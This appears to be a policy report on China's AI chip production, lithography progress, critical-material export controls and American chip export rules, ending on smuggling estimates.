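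Engineers reduce defects by finding which of many production steps causes them, and this requires processing many wafers. With a new lithography machine, they may not know whether a flaw comes from the machine or from another step. Experienced people can shorten the process. SMIC became a global company after Liang Mong Song arrived from TSMC and Samsung with a group of engineers, although it is still several generations behind TSMC.

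Yield may also explain why Huawei's Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would have less processing power than its Ascend 910C of 2025. McGuire, who pointed out the drop in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and SMIC would have to make most of the new ones.

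### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) cuts the time AI chips spend waiting for data. It consists of stacked layers of memory beside the processor, with thousands of tiny connections between the two. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 per cent of production. CXMT, the leading Chinese producer, is about three to four years behind them in HBM development.

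Packaging joins the processor and memory on a base of fine wiring. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers add computing power by putting several dies in one package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and a failure wastes all the parts inside. TSMC plans to more than double the size of its largest packages between 2026 and 2028.

China is stronger in packaging than in lithography because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei hopes to use this strength to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Chinese firms can still import most of the machines that bond the layers, including those from the leading suppliers, EV Group and Besi. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

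### How far behind is Huawei?

Epoch AI's study combines these stages to estimate how much computing power Huawei can produce. It starts with the memory available for each type of Ascend chip in 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
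| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million chips, against an estimated 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips average about 0.6 each, or 880,000 in total, and Nvidia's average about 3.9, or 23 million in total. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

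High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the binding constraint. Fewer than a sixth of Huawei's chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM, and the stockpile that Chinese firms built before American restrictions took effect is likely to run out during the year. Because of the shortage, Huawei appears to have designed the 950PR with slower memory and aimed it at the part of inference that depends least on memory speed, saving its HBM for the 950DT.

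Epoch AI next asks what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It splits the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap is narrowing because CXMT is expanding quickly, but the performance gap is widening because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Without EUV, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia is adopting. SMIC will keep improving, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense. Nvidia can also put more of these denser dies in each package.

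Epoch AI concludes that the constraint on Huawei starts to shift from memory to chip performance by 2028. Memory would still limit how many chips Huawei could make, but the chips' weak performance would limit how much computing power each gigabyte added. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese producers that year, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to roughly 11 million, which is still only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion.

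### How reliable is the estimate?

In the smuggling scenario, Epoch AI assumes that SMIC could make enough processor dies for all the extra memory and that packaging firms could assemble them. It makes the same assumptions in its other projections to 2028. If processors or packaging ran short before memory did, Huawei's output would be lower than projected.

Other assumptions could make the figures too low. The 2028 projection leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not include more such chips, but Huawei could change those plans if the HBM shortage continued. The estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 is also sensitive to timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that turning a memory wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together these assumptions cut the estimate of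 Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A rougher estimate from AI Frontiers is that Chinese HBM would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 for Huawei alone.

Analysts disagree even about how many AI chips Huawei has already made. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025. McGuire used that figure as a deliberately high assumption and reported other estimates as low as 200,000. These disagreements matter less when comparing Huawei with Nvidia because the gap is so large. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would have only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

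The choice of measure matters more, because H100-equivalents compare theoretical processing power and leave out differences in software, which currently favour Nvidia, and in memory speed, where Huawei does better. Measured by total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of inference, the gap using only Chinese HBM falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. Nvidia may also give its 2028 chips less memory than it first planned.

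Epoch AI also considered a much more favourable scenario for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM manufacturing capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI describes this calculation as far rougher than the others, but it suggests that more memory alone will not close the gap by 2030.

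### China's own lithography machines

China has replaced foreign equipment much faster in some parts of chipmaking than in others. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese suppliers provided more than 40 per cent of the etching and thin-film deposition machines that Chinese chipmakers bought in 2025, but only 18 per cent of the lithography machines. Most of those were for older chips or for packaging.

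In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, identified it as the state-owned Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from two earlier lithography projects. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

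DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a few days later that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines to chip factories for testing. The machines reportedly print 28 nm features in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Many critical components come from Japan, and supply delays have limited production. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

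China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. A government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers. It produces EUV light, but by August 2026 it was not known to have exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Other Chinese groups are working on the light source alone. Researchers in Harbin have reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's current machines. The start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype that it says produces more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. It may also have measured the light at the plasma. ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost, so the two figures may not be comparable.

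### A forecast and the news that followed

In June 2026, a month before the reports about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project published its forecast of when Chinese machines would enter large-scale commercial use. It used two methods. One starts from the date China's effort began and adds the time the global industry needed to reach that stage. The other finds the ASML machine most similar to China's latest and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there.

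| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by the global industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Time taken from a comparable ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The AI Futures Project judged that China's best immersion prototype in 2025 was similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML introduced a machine suitable for 7 nm chips in 2015, and TSMC began producing such chips in 2018. At the same pace, China would have a suitable machine of its own in 2033 and begin producing 7 nm chips with it in 2036.

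The July reports are compatible with a forecast of the mid-2030s. They describe a handful of machines that are still being tested and are mainly suited to 28 nm chips, whereas the forecast concerns large-scale production at 7 nm. The AI Futures Project already knew that Chinese developers hoped to start mass production in 2027, and it expected their machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna has reached in 2026 the point ASML reached in 2009, the second method gives 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier than before.

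Even that adjustment depends on anonymous sources. By August 2026 nobody had shown the machine in public or disclosed its hourly wafer output or how precisely it aligns wafers. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for wafers from a working production line, with published speed and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027. At 20 machines a year, China would need about nine years to match the roughly 180 DUV machines it imported between 2021 and 2024.

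The record of SMEE, one of the companies whose staff joined Aishengna, is a good reason to wait for such evidence. SMEE built a prototype of a less advanced 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold very few since. Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's machines, which gave them better yields, so SMEE's engineers got little of the factory experience they needed. Export restrictions now give chipmakers a reason to accept a worse machine, and the government requires at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be Chinese. Aishengna may therefore improve faster than SMEE did.

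### How predictable is catching up?

Forecasts for Chinese lithography differ partly because they predict different milestones. In March 2026 the analyst Dylan Patel predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's own EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right even if China does not use EUV in mass production until the late 2030s. A forecast is of little use to a government unless it specifies what kind of chip the machine must produce, in what quantity, and whether the machine may contain foreign parts.

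The AI Futures Project defines its milestones clearly but bases its dates almost entirely on one company's experience. It also assumes that copying ASML's machines will take about as long as developing them did. That assumption would have been wrong for the gas centrifuge, which a small American team quickly reproduced, but better for modern combat aircraft, which are closer to an EUV machine in complexity.

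China also has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, has recruited former ASML employees, and can take apart machines it bought before the restrictions. Sources in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees. The government can also fund suppliers with no immediate prospect of profit, and AI systems may speed up some of the software and design work. But China's suppliers and chipmakers are less experienced than ASML's partners were, and a delay in a single component can hold up the whole machine. The AI Futures Project lists these factors without estimating how many years each would add or subtract, so the ranges in its table probably understate the uncertainty.

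The leaders will keep improving while China catches up. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and was making 2 nm chips by 2026. If China could make 7 nm chips in large quantities on its own machines by 2035, it would reach that level 17 years after TSMC did. Those chips could still train any model that needs only a fixed amount of compute, if China had enough chips and electricity.

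## What happens when a country withholds a specialised material?

Chip factories need specialised materials as well as machines, and a few countries dominate the supply of several of these materials. A country that withholds one can stop foreign factories within weeks. The factories usually recover within months, using stocks, new licences or purchases through other countries. Their dependence on the supplier lasts much longer, because a new refining industry takes many years to build. Supplier countries still have reason to avoid cutting off exports, since the countries they target often control something the suppliers need.

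### Common in the ground, scarce in usable form

Rare earths are a group of 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in strong magnets, lasers and catalysts. Most are not especially rare. The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* ranks cerium as the 25th most abundant of 78 common elements in the Earth's crust. But deposits rich enough to mine are uncommon, and each contains a mixture of many rare earths. These are hard to separate because they are chemically similar, though uranium isotopes are harder to separate for the same reason. After separation, other plants must turn the oxides into metals, then alloys, then magnets.

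China's share of world production rises at each stage from mining to magnet-making. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets.

A country can have large mines and still depend on imports. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, estimates that the United States mined 45,500 tons of rare earths in 2024 but produced only 4,300 tons of refined compounds and metals. It exported 37,500 tons of ore and compounds, and imported all its refined heavy rare earths, a subgroup that includes dysprosium and terbium, which improve the performance of magnets.

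Gallium, a metal used in LEDs and in chips for military and telecommunications equipment, is scarce for a different reason. China accounts for 99 per cent of primary production, the first stage of recovery. Producers recover gallium mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million, or one kilogram in 20 tonnes. Even at that concentration, Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts the gallium in the world's bauxite at over 1 million tons, more than 1,000 years of production at the 2025 rate. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and the United States has produced none since 1987. American imports of the metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025, so a competitor has little to gain by entering the market.

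### Four responses to a cut-off

A country that loses access to a material can use its stocks, find new supply, substitute something else or use less.

| Response | How soon it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | At once, if the stock already exists | The stock runs out |
| Using less | Weeks for rationing, years for redesigned products | Some uses are essential |
| Substitution | Months for simple uses, years for demanding ones | Some uses have no good substitute |
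| New supply | Usually several years | Equipment, skill and cost |

The protection that a stock gives depends on how much supply continues:

Time covered = stock ÷ (normal use − continuing supply)

American gallium users held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and used 19,000 kilograms that year. Their stock would last about nine weeks if all supply stopped, or 18 weeks if half continued. A larger reserve would be cheap. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of the magnet rare earths and magnets that countries outside China import from exposed sources would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. But a country has to build its reserve before supplies are restricted. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), China's controls required a committed end use for every export, which made it difficult for buyers to rebuild their stocks.

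Whether a substitute exists depends heavily on what the material is used for. Some glassmakers replaced cerium oxide with zirconium in polishing powder, and light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several products. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium-based chips in many military applications. Over time, using less of a material can help more than replacing it. After the 2010 dispute with China, Japan's government worked with industry to reduce demand for rare earths, and the country's total demand is now 30 per cent below its 2010 level.

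New supply is slow to develop because refining requires equipment and expertise as well as ore. The IEA reports that equipment can take several years to obtain, and that outsiders lack practical knowledge of separation and magnet-making. Existing plants outside China, including their planned expansions, would meet about a quarter of the refining demand and less than a fifth of the magnet demand expected outside China in 2035.

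### Five interruptions compared

| Case | Size of the cut | Price | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber to the United States, from 1941 | About 90% of natural rubber | Controlled by the government | About three years, with synthetic rubber |
| Rare earths to Japan, 2010 | Shipments stopped, then faced delays | Cerium rose about 36-fold, partly because of earlier quotas | About ten weeks for shipments |
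| Chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | Imports of one chemical from Japan fell by over 80% | No comparable figure | No major stoppage at chip factories |
| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | Licences for all buyers, then a ban on sales to the United States | Gallium rose 75% in China in 16 months | American imports rose during the ban |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Exports fell sharply for two months | Up to six times higher in Europe than in China | Months for volumes, longer for prices |

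Japan's wartime conquest of South-East Asia cut the United States off from its main source of rubber. The government rationed tyres within weeks, paid for synthetic rubber plants and had competing companies share their patents. Synthetic output rose from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to over 700,000 tons in 1944, about as much rubber as the country had used in a normal year before the war. This increase was unusually fast, but chemists had already invented the material, the country had plenty of oil and alcohol to make it from, and the plants did not have to compete with cheap imports.

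In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Japanese companies then reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain within days. Shipments fully resumed on 29 November, according to a timeline from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications.

China denied imposing an embargo, and some researchers doubt that there was one. China had already cut its 2010 export quota by 40 per cent from the previous year, and Ifri, a French research institute, noted at the time that exporters were quickly using it up. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, reply that all 31 trading firms in a Japanese government survey reported obstacles, and that even producers with unused quota had stopped exporting. They also argue that monthly trade figures, which show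 no clear fall, are too broad to reveal a short interruption in exports of the most valuable elements.

The survey and the timing make it likely that there was a deliberate stoppage, but not that it had a large effect on prices. Human Progress, an advocacy website, reports that cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 at a later peak. The quota cut applied to every country and must explain some of that increase. It is unclear how much the stoppage influenced the captain's release, because China was also detaining four Japanese citizens and restricting official contacts.

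In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays. It cited security as the reason. South Korean manufacturers used their stocks, bought elsewhere and helped domestic suppliers to improve. Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches chips, lost much of their Korean business. Light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips were harder to replace, but Japan continued to license their export. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

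China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25,000 kilograms, and their average price rose by about 30 per cent. Since China makes nearly all primary gallium, much of this metal probably came from there through other countries. A ban on sales to one country is hard to enforce when buyers elsewhere can resell. Licensing all exports does more to restrict supply, and the IEA reports that in spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

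In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some American and European carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories, because they had too few magnets in stock to continue without deliveries. The interruption was brief, and S&P Global reports that China's magnet exports fell by only 1.3 per cent over the whole year. The annual total is therefore a poor measure of China's leverage in April and May.

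### Does withholding a material destroy the leverage?

Withholding a material encourages the target to find another source. Within two weeks of the 2010 stoppage, Japanese officials were negotiating with Mongolia about new mines, and Japan and the United States were soon exploring projects in California, Australia and Indonesia. Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level, though governments have paid out much less. The leading country's share of rare earth refining fell from more than 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to an IEA finding cited by Enlit, an energy industry publisher.

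Most buyers could afford safer supplies. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. It estimates that full controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of goods that depend on rare earths, and actual losses would be smaller if firms could ration or substitute. But a loss of even 1 per cent of it would exceed the $60 billion that the IEA thinks diversification would cost over a decade.

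The opposing argument is that the dominant supplier can keep its position because its competitors have higher costs and less skill. Refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 to 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Only one company outside China sells equipment for a key process that improves magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. New refineries also face large price swings. Neodymium oxide, a main ingredient of magnets, fell from $134 a kilogram in 2022 to $56 in 2024.

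An invented example shows the investor's problem. Suppose that a Chinese refinery sells a unit of material for $100, that a foreign one spends $150 to make it, and that controls raise the price outside China to $500. If controls apply in a fraction p of years, the foreign refinery covers its running costs only when:

500p + 100(1 − p) ≥ 150

That requires p to be at least 0.125, or one year in eight. The refinery would need high prices more often than that to repay its construction cost, and nobody can predict how often they will occur, because that depends on the Chinese government's decisions. Short, rare interruptions could therefore give China leverage without making a competitor profitable.

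Governments can take over this risk with a contract for difference, which guarantees the producer a fixed price. At a guaranteed price of $150, the government would pay the refinery $50 a unit in an ordinary year. Under a two-way contract, the refinery would pay the government $350 a unit during a shortage.

Japan has tried for longer than any other country to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths, with mixed results. Ifri-CIGS (2012) calculates that Japan bought 82 per cent of its rare earth imports directly from China in 2010. The share then fell, but *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* puts Japan's dependence back at around 70 per cent. Japan's total demand is also 30 per cent lower, so it may need about 40 per cent less from China than in 2010. This suggests that Japan has reduced its exposure considerably without ending it, but the estimate is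 rough because the figures come from different sources and may not measure dependence in the same way.

Synthetic rubber replaced a dominant supplier far more quickly, but under wartime conditions that today's rare earth refiners do not have. On balance, the evidence suggests that dependence on materials that are difficult to refine can last for decades unless governments keep supporting alternatives after prices fall.

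### The truce of November 2025

In October 2025 China added five rare earths to its export controls and claimed the right to license foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths. The next month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended these rules for a year. It also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

In November 2026, China extended both suspensions, but only until January 2027. The pause on the October rules runs until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the minerals ban runs until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

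China kept some export controls in place during both suspensions. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser says that China still prohibits exports to American military users. China can therefore slow deliveries by delaying licences, even if it never revives the suspended rules.

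### How retaliation limits the use of choke points

The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 10, 2027*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as an exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions. The American suspension also lasts until 10 January 2027.

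China and the United States can now each expect the other to respond if they tighten their controls. China introduced its minerals ban in 2024 in retaliation for American limits on chip sales. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The threat of retaliation has not prevented every new restriction. Days before another Trump–Xi summit in November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. China warned of countermeasures but still extended the pause on its minerals ban.

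The two sides' controls also work at different speeds. A shortage of magnets can close a car factory within weeks, while a shortage of chips or chipmaking machines may slow an industry over several years. This gives China an advantage in a short confrontation. If each country manages to replace the other's products, both will have less to lose from a new cut-off, and the threat of retaliation will restrain them less.

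Controls aimed at one country can also harm others. In January 2026 China tightened exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Japan is one of the few countries besides China that make rare earth magnets. S&P Global quotes a warning that a shortage there would eventually affect companies throughout the global supply chain. Those companies include customers that had turned to Japan to reduce their dependence on China.

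## Do export controls keep AI chips from the countries they target?

American export controls have probably left Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would otherwise have bought, but they have not cut those companies off from AI chips. Smugglers have brought some restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented time on others in foreign data centres. The United States has rewritten its rules several times to close such gaps, but in December 2025 it began to allow some sales again. It is still unclear whether the controls will hold back China's chip industry in the long run or help it grow.

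### What CoCom denied the Soviet bloc

The main precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its main allies used it to agree on which goods not to sell to communist countries. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, such as fast computers and advanced machine tools. CoCom had no courts or inspectors, so each government had to license and police its own companies.

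The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls helped the Soviet Union make its submarines quieter. In 1980 it wanted Japanese milling machines that could cut smoother, quieter propellers, but no CoCom member could legally sell it these machines. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, colluded with the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg to win a $17 million contract. A lawyer who investigated the sale said Toshiba Machine's top managers had authorised it.

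Toshiba was one of several companies that sold machine tools to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years. Many ended up in military plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's claim that the Soviet Union already had French submarine equipment. Toshiba had an obvious reason to play down its sale, but the Norwegian findings make the claim more plausible. If the claim was true, Toshiba's sale did less damage than its fame suggests, and CoCom's controls on machine tools were weaker than they would seem from that scandal alone.

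In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel treated the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings and recommended ways to make the controls more effective. But investigations of this kind cover only what got through, not what the Soviet Union tried and failed to buy, so they are a poor guide to CoCom's overall effect.

### Why limits on computer speed kept rising

The United States kept its own limits on computer exports after CoCom closed. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China and Russia. The limit rose quickly, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) and reports by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

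| Date of change | New limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 95-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 11 months. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the 1996 rules set different limits for military and civilian buyers in some countries.

The government was trying to keep up with ordinary computers, which improved so fast that any fixed limit soon covered common machines. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several slower computers together. GAO concluded in December 2000 that this had made the controls ineffective, and it called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) still asked for a more thorough analysis to justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

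AI chips should be easier to control than those computers were. Many firms could supply an ordinary computer, but only a few, including Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of them. Chinese companies can link weaker chips together too, but they need far more of them, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that such chips use is scarce in China. But as with those computers, each time Nvidia releases a faster chip, its older ones look less sensitive and banning their sale becomes harder to justify.

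### How the American chip rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export controls on chips, which it says are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces most of the revisions to these rules, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the rule on memory.

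| Date | Change | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China | China could buy the best chips directly |
| October 2023 | Limits on more chips, on some Middle Eastern countries and on Chinese companies' operations abroad | Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese firms could import what they needed to make their own chips |
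| January 2025 | Licences for chip exports worldwide (never enforced) | Chips could reach Chinese users through other countries |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence | None, since this relaxed the controls |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Smuggling and rented access |

Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the 2022 limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and the model's success in December 2024 suggests that the first limits were too loose to stop a capable developer. Because V3 was trained on American chips, its success is not evidence that Chinese companies can manage without them.

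The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last weeks in office. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally replace the rule until November 2026. Reuters reports that in the meantime data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

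President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government as a fee. The next month, a new rule had BIS review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is an advanced chip, but Nvidia has introduced two better generations after it, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) says the most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are for a qualifying American-owned company. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre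 anywhere in the world also needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months, but would need more than 50 years for a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Linked data centres that work as one count as a single facility, which makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster from several small ones. A company that only runs finished models can more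 easily split the work between separate sites, so the rule will probably restrict frontier training more than inference.

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and pay foreign factories to make them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, these companies can no longer avoid a licence by assessing their own designs, and Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments while waiting for approval.

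The legal basis for the remote access rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

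### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Congress was close to adding further restrictions. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed the 2026 version.

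The defence bill was also due to include the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines, and direct the US government to impose limits itself after a period of negotiation. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version lets the company apply for permission.

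Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking, and an industry group it belongs to called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia has since told some cloud companies outside the United States they must use its own tracking software. Tracking would make chips harder to divert secretly. It would do nothing by itself to stop rented access, because a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

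### Licensed sales

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

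Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records list large approved orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

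An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If the sales had gone ahead, the 879,000 H200s approved would therefore have provided about as much processing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 (880,000 H100-equivalents). The 3.4 million requested would have provided almost four times as much. Requests may exceed what customers would have bought, but they suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than domestic manufacturers could supply.

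The approvals also raised doubts about who would use the chips. More than 30 per cent were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

### Smuggling

The largest smuggling figure comes from a single criminal case. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, much of it servers containing Nvidia chips. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost $30,000 to $50,000, that sum would pay for 50,000 to 83,000 chips. At these assumed prices, the case would have involved less than a tenth as many chips as the government approved for legal sale.

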